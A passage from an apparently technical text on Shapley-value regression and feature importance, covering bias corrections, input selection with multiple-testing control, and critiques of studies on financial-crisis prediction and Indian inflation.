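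Out-of-bag data help only partly, because the model still uses the noise inputs when it predicts new cases. Loecher's first correction multiplies each out-of-bag Shapley value by the observed outcome before averaging. For a noise input, these products average about zero, and the correction removed the spurious importance of the passenger ID. If an input's Shapley values average zero, the average product equals their covariance with the outcome. Dividing it by their variance would give the coefficient of a Shapley regression with those values as its only component.

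Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing SHAP scores in random forests*, proposed a second correction. The analyst splits the data in two, trains a forest on each half, and uses both forests to compute Shapley values for the same half. Each input then has two values per observation, the first from the forest trained on that half and the second from the other forest. For each input, the analyst regresses the second set of values on the first and multiplies the first set by the slope. In a simulation with 240 observations, the two sets agreed closely for the one relevant input, with an $R^2$ of 0.91. For the four noise inputs, the $R^2$ was 0.05 or less, so their values shrank towards zero.

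Unlike a Shapley regression, this second step doesn't use the outcomes. It checks whether two forests agree, so it would miss a mistake that both forests make.

The corrected contributions no longer add up to the prediction. Loecher restores the total by multiplying all the contributions for an observation by a common factor, but this can give absurd results. Suppose a noise input contributes +3 and a real input −1, so the prediction is 2 above the baseline. If their slopes are zero and one, respectively, the corrected contributions are 0 and −1. Restoring the total of 2 requires a factor of −2, which changes the real input's contribution to +2, so an input that lowered the prediction appears to have raised it. Leaving the corrected values unscaled is safer.

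Loecher stresses that this is a bias only if the question is about the real world, since the forest does use the passenger ID. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) offers a correction that lowers the score of inputs whose importance is unstable, without retraining or further data splits. It also cautions that a small importance score is not enough to declare an input completely uninformative.

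### Shap-select

A held-out Shapley regression can also serve as a method for choosing inputs. Kraev, Koseoglu and colleagues (2024), in *shap-select*, developed such a method at the payments company Wise, without citing Joseph's work. It works as follows:

1. Train a model with all the inputs on the training sample.
2. Compute its Shapley values on a validation sample, which is held-out data used for making choices about the model.
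3. Regress the validation outcomes on the Shapley values. For a yes-or-no outcome, use a logistic regression and Shapley values that explain the log-odds.
4. Remove the component with the lowest t-statistic, run the regression again, and repeat.
5. Keep the inputs whose coefficients are positive and significant, by default at the 5% level.

Removing components one at a time keeps useful inputs that duplicate each other from all being discarded. If two components are nearly identical, neither may be significant while both are in the regression, but one can become significant once the other is removed. The t-statistics keep their signs, so components with negative coefficients are removed first. Kraev and colleagues argue that a model would predict better without them. This is true if the contribution is deleted from the existing model, but retraining without the input would also change the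 other contributions.

The rule doesn't depend on the size of a coefficient. For example, the group of "other" inputs in the Brazilian neural network would pass with its coefficient of 0.043.

Kraev and colleagues tested the method on 284,807 credit card transactions, of which 492 were fraudulent. They trained gradient boosting models on 60% of the data and used 20% for validation and 20% for the final test. The F1 score in the table combines the proportion of frauds the model caught with the proportion of its alarms that were correct. Together, the reported accuracy and F1 scores imply how many frauds each model caught and how many mistakes it made (missed frauds plus false alarms).

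| Selection method | Inputs kept | F1 score | Frauds caught | Mistakes | Selection time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shap-select | 6 | 0.870 | 77 | 23 | 22 |
| Largest absolute Shapley values | 15 | 0.869 | 76 | 23 | 7 |
| Boruta | 11 | 0.881 | 78 | 21 | 96 |
| Recursive feature elimination | 15 | 0.857 | 75 | 25 | 13 |
| No selection | 30 | 0.859 | 76 | 25 | – |

Boruta did better than Shap-select in Kraev and colleagues' table, although they write that Shap-select had "the best performance on the test set". Boruta compares each input's importance with that of randomised copies, which supplies the missing zero point. But the methods differ by at most three frauds caught and four mistakes among about 57,000 transactions, and differences this small on one split of one data set can't establish a ranking. The finding that six inputs did about as well as thirty is more convincing.

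The other 24 inputs may still be relevant. The logistic regression had to estimate 30 coefficients from a validation sample with only about 98 frauds, so an input with a weak but real effect could easily miss significance.

### The cost of many tests

The 5% error rate of the held-out test applies to each input separately. With 20 independent noise inputs, the chance that at least one passes is

$$1-0.95^{20}=0.64.$$

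| Noise inputs tested | Expected number accepted | Chance of accepting at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 40% |
| 20 | 1 | 64% |
| 30 | 1.5 | 79% |
| 97 | 4.9 | 99% |

The last row matches the number of predictors in Buckmann and Joseph's largest unemployment models. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 inputs, each needs a p-value of 0.0025 or less, and the chance of any false discovery is at most 5%, even if the tests are correlated. Shap-select applies this correction only when the outcome has several classes, and it corrects for the number of classes rather than the number of inputs.

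The Bonferroni correction can be too strict with hundreds of inputs. An analyst may prefer to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected proportion of noise among the selected inputs. Kraev and colleagues suggest this as a future extension. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate via Model-Agnostic Importance Measures* (2026) controls the rate with a statistic that is symmetric around zero for noise inputs. The number of inputs with a statistic below $-t$ therefore estimates the number of noise inputs above $t$. If 20 inputs are above $t$ and one is below $-t$, about 5% of the 20 selected inputs are probably noise.

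By the same reasoning, negative Shapley regression coefficients can be used to estimate the false discovery rate among the positive ones. In the gradient boosting half of the unemployment table, six inputs had t-statistics above 3.29 and one, M2, had a t-statistic below −3.29, so the estimated rate is one in six. This estimate is very rough because there are only ten inputs and the months overlap, but a strongly negative coefficient should lower a reader's confidence in the positive ones.

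### Testing inputs after selecting them

Selecting inputs and then reporting their p-values from the same sample creates a different problem. Suppose an analyst tests 20 noise inputs, keeps the one with the smallest p-value, and runs a new regression on that input's component alone. The chance pattern that made the input look best is still in the data, so the t-statistic hardly changes. The reported p-value will be below 0.034 half of the time, compared with 3.4% of the time for a noise input chosen in advance.

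The coefficient is also too high on average, because the input was selected partly by luck. Shap-select has the same problem, since it chooses the final regression from a long series of regressions on one validation sample. Cross-fitting doesn't solve the problem if the analyst uses the outcomes from all the folds to choose the inputs.

A third sample fixes this problem. The analyst trains the model on the first sample, selects inputs on the second, and retrains with only those inputs. A single Shapley regression on the third sample then gives valid p-values, because the analyst did not use its outcomes to select the inputs. If several inputs remain, the analyst still needs to correct for testing all of them. In the fraud experiment, Kraev and colleagues used their third sample to measure accuracy, but they could also have run this regression on it.

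Splitting the held-out data makes real inputs harder to detect. Suppose there are 20 inputs, and one real input has an expected t-statistic of 3 on all the held-out data. With the Bonferroni correction, this input passes about 58% of the time. If the analyst divides the held-out data into two halves and requires significance at the 5% level in both, the expected t-statistic in each half is only 2.1, and the input passes both tests about 47% of the time. Both procedures keep the chance of accepting at least one of 20 noise inputs at about 5%, so Bonferroni is the better choice if the analyst only wants a list of inputs. Splitting is worthwhile when the analyst also wants to report p-values or coefficients for the selected inputs.

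Stability selection runs a selection method on many random subsamples and keeps the inputs chosen most often. In simulations in *MinShap* (2026), with subsamples of half the data and a threshold of 80%, it controlled false discoveries for three common selection methods. The paper's own approach, which selects inputs through multiple testing, was more efficient.

### Tests of the model and tests of the world

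*SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) connects Shapley values to tests of conditional independence, which check whether an input adds information once certain other inputs are known. Each test applies to one prediction and one coalition $C$. The null hypothesis is that, once the inputs in $C$ are known, learning input $j$ doesn't change the distribution of the model's output.

To run the test, the analyst fills in the missing inputs at random, according to their distribution given the known ones, and records the model's output with $j$ known. The analyst then makes $K$ further draws with $j$ unknown. In the simplest version, the p-value is

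$$p_{j,C}=\frac{1+\text{number of draws with an output at least as high}}{K+1}.$$

With 19 draws, the smallest possible p-value is 0.05. Let $\gamma_{j,C}$ be the average change in the output when $j$ joins $C$, which is one of the brackets in the Shapley formula. For a model that predicts a probability, Teneggi and colleagues prove that

$$E[p_{j,C}]\le 1-\frac{K}{K+1}\gamma_{j,C}.$$

The combined p-value is twice the average of the p-values from the tests for all coalitions, weighted as in the Shapley formula. Averaging the bounds in the same way shows that, with many draws, the expected combined p-value is at most $2(1-\phi_j)$.

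This result links the two fields, but the bound is too loose to be of much use, so an analyst who wants a p-value still has to run the test. In the paper's example, a patient's weight has the largest Shapley value, 0.35. This gives a bound of 1.3, which rules nothing out because a p-value can't exceed one. Guaranteeing an expected p-value of 0.05 would require a Shapley value of 0.975, which means a single input would have to move the predicted probability almost all the way from zero to one.

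The test also can't detect memorised noise, because it doesn't use the real outcomes. If a model has memorised ID numbers, its output depends on them, so a significant result would be correct, but only about the model.

Williamson and Feng's measure in *Efficient nonparametric statistical inference on population feature importance using Shapley values* avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on any one fitted model. It scores a coalition by the accuracy of the best possible prediction from that coalition's inputs alone. An ID number can't improve that prediction, so its true importance is zero. Estimating the measure requires training a separate model for each sampled coalition and checking its accuracy on held-out data.

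In a simulation with 200 inputs, three affected the outcome directly, four were only correlated with those three, and 193 were noise. The simulation generated 1,000 data sets at each of five sample sizes, from 500 to 4,000. The test's false positive rate for the tracked noise input was close to the nominal rate, and the test almost always detected the three direct inputs. It seldom detected the correlated inputs, whose true importance was small but not zero. An analyst can also test whether an input's importance exceeds a chosen minimum, which is often more useful in large samples than testing whether it exceeds zero.

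Williamson and Feng also predicted deaths among intensive care patients from 4,000 records with 37 inputs. The input rankings from boosted trees and neural networks had a rank correlation of 0.71 under their measure, but only 0.37 under average absolute Shapley values. The calculation needed models for only 119 different coalitions and took about two hours. The confidence intervals were wide, which matters when interpreting the rankings.

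### What recent methods allow

Work from 2026 has extended confidence intervals to more kinds of Shapley values. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* gives intervals for average absolute interventional values, which are much like Shapley shares. These intervals describe the true relation between inputs and outcome instead of a fitted model, so a value of zero is meaningful. For an irrelevant input, the estimated variance also goes to zero, so the paper imposes a minimum variance, which the analyst has to choose. This keeps the interval valid but can make it wider than necessary.

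*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) provides intervals for conditional Shapley values. In a simulation with 500 observations and five independent inputs, two of them irrelevant, the 95% intervals contained the true importance 91% to 96% of the time. When testing several inputs, Gnasso recommends a Bonferroni correction or control of the false discovery rate.

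However, this measure divides up the variance of the model's predictions and doesn't use the outcome. In the simulation, the model was the true function, so an input with zero importance in the model also had zero importance in the data-generating process. A forest that had memorised passenger IDs would give the ID a positive importance, and a narrow interval around it wouldn't be evidence that IDs matter for survival. *φ-Table* (2025) has a similar limit. It uses average absolute Shapley values to choose which inputs to include in a regression table, but the table summarises the model's predictions, so its p-values don't test whether those predictions are right.

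van de Wiel, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *How important are the genes to explain the outcome*, come closer to Joseph's purpose. They use patients' individual Shapley values to test whether an input matters for the real outcome, given the trained model. Their data cover 845 people with colorectal cancer, 253 of whom had a relapse or other recorded event, along with a large number of gene measurements. Treating all the genetic information as one input replaces a vast number of tests with a single one. However, another model trained on the same patients could give a different answer.

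## Financial crises and Indian inflation: few and dependent observations

Each of the 845 cancer patients is a separate case. Researchers who study whole economies seldom have hundreds of separate cases, and the events they study tend to occur together. Two published Shapley regressions have this problem, one predicting financial crises in 17 countries and the other explaining inflation in India.

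### Forty-nine crises

Bluwstein, Buckmann, Joseph and colleagues (2021), in *Credit growth, the yield curve and financial crisis prediction*, tried to predict financial crises one or two years before they began. A journal version appeared in the *Journal of International Economics* in 2023. The data cover 17 advanced economies from 1870 to 2016, with one row per country and year. They left out each crisis year and the four years after it, the world wars, the later 1930s and all rows with missing values. Of the remaining 1,249 rows, 95 fall in the two years before a crisis, and these belong to 49 crises.

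Ten of the twelve inputs describe the country itself. They include the growth of credit relative to GDP and the slope of the yield curve, which is the long-term interest rate minus the short-term rate. The other two are global inputs that average credit growth and the slope over all the other countries.

The best model was extremely randomised trees, which resembles a random forest but chooses its candidate split points at random. Its AUC was 0.87, meaning that it had an 87% chance of giving a randomly chosen pre-crisis row a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen quiet one. Logistic regression, the standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, reached 0.82. When the researchers set both models to catch 80% of the pre-crisis rows, the trees raised false alarms in 18% of quiet years and logistic regression in 31%.

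The table gives the main results of the Shapley regression for the trees. The signs come from an ordinary logistic regression.

| Input | Coefficient | Standard error | p-value | Share | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global slope | 0.55 | 0.11 | 0.000 | 0.23 | − |
| Global credit | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.000 | 0.18 | + |
| Domestic slope | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.001 | 0.11 | − |
| Domestic credit | 0.34 | 0.08 | 0.000 | 0.11 | + |
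| Consumer prices | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.07 | − |
| Debt service | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.472 | 0.05 | + |
| Investment | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.010 | 0.04 | + |
| Stock market | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.039 | 0.04 | − |

### A regression for yes-or-no outcomes

A reader used to Joseph's other tables might conclude that the model relies far too heavily on the global slope, since 0.55 is well below one. That would be a mistake, because one is no longer the benchmark. The outcome is either 0 or 1, so Bluwstein and colleagues ran a logistic regression on the Shapley components:

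$$\log\frac{P_i}{1-P_i}=\beta_0+\sum_k\beta_k\,\frac{\phi_k(x_i)}{\operatorname{sd}(\phi_k)} .$$

Here $P_i$ is the probability that row $i$ precedes a crisis. The left side is in log-odds, while the contributions $\phi_k$ are parts of a predicted probability, each measured in its own standard deviations. A coefficient of 0.55 means a contribution one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds of a crisis by $e^{0.55}$, or about 1.7.

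In a perfect model, a component's coefficient would depend on how much the component varies. Near the average probability of 7.6%, one extra percentage point raises the log-odds by about 0.14. If the global slope's contributions had a standard deviation of four percentage points, a perfectly scaled component would have a coefficient of about 0.57. The reported 0.55 could therefore be almost exactly right, but the table doesn't give the standard deviation needed to check.

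Even without the division by the standard deviation, no single coefficient would be correct at every probability. At a probability of 30%, one extra percentage point adds only 0.05 to the log-odds. Shap-select avoids this by computing Shapley values for the log-odds, so the coefficients should again be compared with one. This is awkward for tree ensembles, which can predict a probability of exactly zero, where the log-odds are minus infinity.

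The test for a positive coefficient still works on either scale. Bluwstein and colleagues doubled the p-values to allow for the random division into folds, and the printed values for positive coefficients fit this rule. The three inputs with negative coefficients (public debt, broad money and the current account) have printed p-values of 0.374, 0.810 and 0.436. This one-sided test must give a p-value above one half when the estimated coefficient is negative, so at least 0.374 and 0.436 are wrong. None of the three inputs would be significant after a correction.

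In a separate table of interactions, the p-values match a one-sided test without the doubling. Doubling would raise the p-value for the interaction between global and domestic credit from 0.036 to 0.072. The strongest interaction, between the global slope and domestic credit, has a p-value of 0.001 and would still be clearly significant after doubling.

### Why crises count for more than rows

With a yes-or-no outcome, the rarer answer limits the precision. For a component measured in standard deviations, with a modest effect and little overlap with the other components, the standard error is approximately

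$$\operatorname{se}(\hat\beta)\approx\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_0}},$$

where $n_1$ is the number of pre-crisis rows and $n_0$ the number of quiet ones. The formula resembles the one for comparing two averages, because the regression essentially compares the contributions before crises with those in quiet years.

| Data | Pre-crisis rows | Quiet rows | Approximate standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
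| Actual data | 95 | 1,154 | 0.107 |
| Twice as many quiet years | 95 | 2,308 | 0.105 |
| Twice as many pre-crisis rows | 190 | 1,154 | 0.078 |
| One row per crisis | 49 | 1,154 | 0.146 |

More than a thousand additional quiet years would improve the precision by only 2%, while 95 additional pre-crisis rows would improve it by 27%. The standard errors in the study, 0.07 to 0.11, are about what the formula gives for 95 independent pre-crisis rows. But the two years before a crisis are hardly independent, and Bluwstein and colleagues call them "highly correlated" when explaining why they keep both in the same fold. If the second year adds no information, the standard errors should be more than a third larger, as in the last row of the table.

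The regression uses standard errors clustered by country-year, which allow rows from the same country and year to depend on each other. Bluwstein and colleagues repeated the cross-validation 100 times and put all 100 sets of Shapley values into the regression, so each country-year appears 100 times. Clustering keeps these copies from counting as new evidence, but the standard errors still assume that Germany in 2006 and Germany in 2007 are independent, as are Germany and France in 2007.

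### Many countries, one crisis

Bluwstein and colleagues date the start of the global financial crisis to 2008 in 15 of the 17 countries. Up to 30 of the 95 pre-crisis rows would then come from a single episode. The countries' banks had lent to each other and held similar assets, so these rows are not 15 separate tests of whether credit growth leads to crises.

The effect on the standard errors can be estimated much as for overlapping months. If $c$ countries share a year, the variance of a coefficient grows by a factor of about $1+(c-1)\rho_\phi\rho_\varepsilon$, where $\rho_\phi$ and $\rho_\varepsilon$ are the correlations of the component and of the regression residual between countries in the same year. The next table uses 15 countries per year. For the domestic inputs, it uses the median correlations between pairs of countries that Bluwstein and colleagues report, 0.29 for the slope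 and 0.10 for credit growth. A global input is nearly the same for every country, so the table uses a correlation of one.

| Component | t-statistic from the study | If $\rho_\varepsilon=0.1$ | If $\rho_\varepsilon=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global slope | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| Global credit | 4.1 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| Domestic slope | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Domestic credit | 4.3 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

With the doubled p-values, significance at the 5% level requires a t-statistic of about 1.96. The two values of $\rho_\varepsilon$ are guesses, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The global inputs have the largest shares and lose the most significance, while domestic credit becomes the best-supported input because credit booms differ more from country to country. Clustering by year would replace the guesses with an estimate, and clustering by crisis episode would also cover neighbouring years. *Replication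 Material for "Credit Growth, the Yield Curve and Financial Crisis Prediction"* (Buckmann, 2023) supplies the code and data for the journal version, so other researchers could make this check.

### What happens when shared years stay together

Bluwstein and colleagues examined the same dependence in their data splits, and did so thoroughly. They compared four rules for assigning rows to folds.

| Rows that must stay in the same fold | AUC |
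|---|---|
| No restriction | 0.91 |
| Both years before the same crisis (main results) | 0.87 |
| All countries in the same year | 0.88 |
| Both restrictions | 0.77 |

The third rule can still put 2006 in the training data and 2007 in the test data. Only the last rule keeps the run-up to the global crisis on one side of the split, and accuracy drops sharply under that rule. The trees still beat logistic regression by at least four percentage points of AUC under every rule.

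According to the researchers, the drop occurs because a model cannot learn the importance of global credit if its training data omit the run-up to 2008. This is plausible, but if most of the model's evidence about global credit comes from one episode, the coefficient of 0.33 mainly describes that episode. The researchers' comparison of periods supports this reading, since global credit was the dominant predictor only in the global financial crisis. They also state in their summary that credit growth is usually harmless below about 3% a year, particularly at the global level, and becomes dangerous above it. That claim is based on the plotted curve, whose steep part probably depends heavily on the same few years.

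A model can also predict crises by recognising the year, without learning any economics. In an earlier design, the global inputs had the same value for every country in a year. Bluwstein and colleagues shuffled these values between years, which destroyed their economic meaning, but the trees still reached an AUC of 0.82 with a single shuffled input because its value identified the year. Leaving each country out of its own global average mostly solved the problem, and the two global inputs then gave AUCs of only 0.58 and 0.62 when used alone. Together they might still identify some years, which would be another reason for the drop to 0.77.

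For a stricter test, the researchers trained the models only on earlier years and forecast each year from 1946 to 2016. The trees had an AUC of 0.81 and logistic regression 0.79, a difference that was not statistically significant. From 2004 on, the two were practically equal, at 0.870 and 0.867. The evidence that the more flexible model predicts better therefore comes mostly from cross-validation.

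The findings on domestic credit and the global slope are more robust. Both helped to distinguish pre-crisis years before the Second World War and again around 1990, and the main results held when the researchers fitted separate models to the periods before and after the war. In an ordinary logistic regression, the domestic slope remained significant for the 26 pre-crisis rows without a nearby recession (p = 0.012), so it does more than predict recessions. The global slope did not remain significant in this test. The evidence for investment and the stock market, which Bluwstein and colleagues call useful supplementary indicators, is weaker. The stock market's t-statistic is only about 2, so any correction would make it insignificant.

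### Ninety-three quarters of Indian inflation

The Phillips curve relates inflation to slack in the economy, and in its usual form inflation rises when the economy runs above its normal capacity. Pratap, Pawar and Sengupta (2025), in *Non-linear Phillips Curve for India*, used a random forest to look for non-linearity in this relation, with 93 quarters of data from the start of 2000 to the start of 2023. The forest's 21 inputs were expected inflation, the previous quarter's inflation, four lags of the output gap (how far output is from its trend), and current and past values of rainfall, the oil price and the exchange rate.

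The researchers tested the models on the last 24 quarters and refitted every model each quarter. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the forest's root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 1.06 percentage points. Ordinary linear regression had an error of 1.78, and LASSO, a linear method that drops weak inputs, had 1.34. Repeating the latest inflation rate did best, with an error of 0.94.

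The Shapley regression uses the entire sample rather than following this split. Even if the forest had trained only on the quarters before the test period, its training data would have included about three-quarters of the outcomes in the regression. All 21 coefficients are positive, which would be surprising on held-out data, where a useless input gets a negative coefficient about half the time. The US unemployment table, which did use held-out forecasts, had negative coefficients for both models.

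The sample is also smaller than it looks. Inflation is measured as the change in prices over a year, so neighbouring quarters share three of their four quarters of price changes. The 89 quarters left after allowing for lags contain about 22 separate years. The regression uses these quarters to estimate 22 coefficients, an intercept and 21 slopes. The table reports significance stars but no standard errors.

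| Input | Coefficient | Share coefficient in the table | Approximate share without the intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected inflation | 1.033∗∗∗ | 0.159∗∗∗ | 57% |
| Previous inflation | 0.951∗∗∗ | 0.075∗∗∗ | 27% |
| Rainfall | 1.621∗∗∗ | −0.008∗∗∗ | 3% |
| Output gap | 1.958∗∗∗ | 0.004∗∗∗ | 1% |

Pratap and colleagues gave the intercept, which is just average inflation (6.268%), a share of 0.719. This is unusual because Joseph's share divides up only the inputs' contributions, and the last column corrects for it.

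### Checking the sentences drawn from the table

Pratap and colleagues write that the model "accurately captures" the effect of expected inflation, which contributes 15.9%. They base the first claim on the coefficient and the second on the share, but neither number can support these claims because of how they measured expectations. They had no long survey series, so they estimated the trend in actual inflation and moved it forward by one quarter. "Expected" inflation for a given quarter is thus the next quarter's trend, which is estimated partly from the inflation rate the model is supposed to explain. Comparing a series with its own smoothed version would be expected to give a coefficient close to one, so such a coefficient is weak evidence about whether people's expectations drive prices.

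The sentence on previous inflation describes it as well aligned but "slightly overestimated", and turns the coefficient of 0.951 into "9.51%", although a coefficient is not a percentage. Without a standard error, readers also cannot tell whether 0.951 differs from one. The broader finding that past inflation helps to predict current inflation is sound. Repeating the latest rate gives good one-quarter forecasts, which confirms the finding without Shapley values. Part of this persistence comes from the overlap between neighbouring annual rates.

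They also conclude that the model underestimates the effects of rainfall and the output gap, since both coefficients are well above one. This reading is correct, but a random forest tends to produce such coefficients on its training data anyway. Averaging many trees pulls its predictions towards the mean, and the regression corrects for this with coefficients above one. Eighteen of the 21 coefficients are above one, so the pattern probably reflects the forest more than anything particular to rainfall or the output gap.

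The researchers take the "positive contributions" of rainfall and the output gap as evidence that both are relevant. But the signs come from a linear regression, not from the forest. For rainfall, the text gives a share of +0.005, but the table has −0.008 beside the coefficient of 1.621. The minus sign is more plausible, since good rains usually make food cheaper. For the output gap, the table has a plus sign, but the researchers report elsewhere that their linear regression found a negative relation. The two results may refer to different lags or to regressions with different inputs.

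The conclusion that the output gap is among the "primary drivers" of inflation has the least support. The output gap accounts for about 1% of the inputs' contributions, and even doubling its contributions, as the coefficient suggests, would leave it far behind the two inflation measures. Its relation to inflation is also unlikely to look the same in another period. Pratap and colleagues' charts show the linear estimate rising and falling over two decades, with a possible break after India adopted inflation targeting in 2016. *Understanding Inflation Dynamics in India* (2025) reports that the output gap is insignificant and uses excess money balances instead.

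Their finding that supply shocks other than rainfall have only a marginal effect calls for similar caution. Each shock's share is split over five quarters, which makes every entry small. The effect of an earlier oil or food shock is also counted in the shares of previous inflation and the trend. Ball, Chari and Mishra (2016), in *Understanding Inflation in India*, found that headline inflation fluctuates because of large price changes in certain industries, mostly those producing food and energy. Both results can be true, because a shock can have a small share in a model that includes recent inflation and still have a large effect on prices.

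### Thresholds in the learned curves

The claim of a nonlinear Phillips curve depends on the plots, because coefficients and shares cannot show nonlinearity. In the forest, predicted inflation jumps when expected inflation passes about 4.75% and again at about 7.25%. The effect of previous inflation rises sharply between 5% and 6%. The curve for the output gap differs between positive and negative values.

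Trees always predict in steps, so steps alone are weak evidence of thresholds in the economy. The plot for expected inflation also evaluates the model at only ten points between the lowest and highest values. Trend inflation in the study ranges from 1.8% to 8.4%, which puts these points about 0.7 percentage points apart, with one at 4.75%. The true first jump, if there is one, could be anywhere in the intervals on either side of that point. One of the output-gap plots leaves out the pandemic quarter of mid-2020, an extreme value that could easily change the curve's shape. Refitting the forest on separate halves of the sample would show whether the jumps stay in place, though each half would cover only about eleven years.

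### What the robustness checks cover

Pratap and colleagues ran many checks, all on forecast accuracy. They replaced the method for estimating the trend and the output gap, combined the supply shocks into one series, and tried a measure of expectations based on internet searches. With the full set of inputs, the forest beat LASSO at one-quarter forecasts each time, with errors of 1.34, 1.29 and 1.14 against 1.71, 1.35 and 1.50. The forest's advantage over linear models therefore doesn't depend on a particular measure of slack or expectations. The forest was also narrowly ahead before the pandemic (1.21 against 1.29) and clearly ahead after it began (0.92 against 1.39).

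The results for longer horizons are harder to trust. In the main comparison, the forest's error falls from 1.06 one quarter ahead to 0.89 four quarters ahead. Forecasts normally get worse at longer horizons, so an improvement suggests that the model received information from after the forecast date. In a later table, the error rises from 0.95 to 1.81, which is no better than a simple model of past inflation. A formal ranking test also puts the forest first, but it counts twelve combinations of horizon and specification as separate data sets when they all use largely the same 24 quarters.

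None of the checks re-estimates the Shapley regression, so they don't support its coefficients, shares or stars. A proper test would need a model for each test quarter that was fitted without its outcome, and the quarterly refitting already provides these. Twenty-four quarters are too few to estimate 21 slopes, but the researchers could combine the inputs into three groups: past and expected inflation, the output gap, and supply shocks. Even then, the test would rest on about six separate years. A larger gain would require a different kind of data. *How Steep is the Phillips Curve in Developing Economies?* uses such data for India, measuring how individual firms pass cost shocks on to their prices, so it has observations on many firms instead of one national series.
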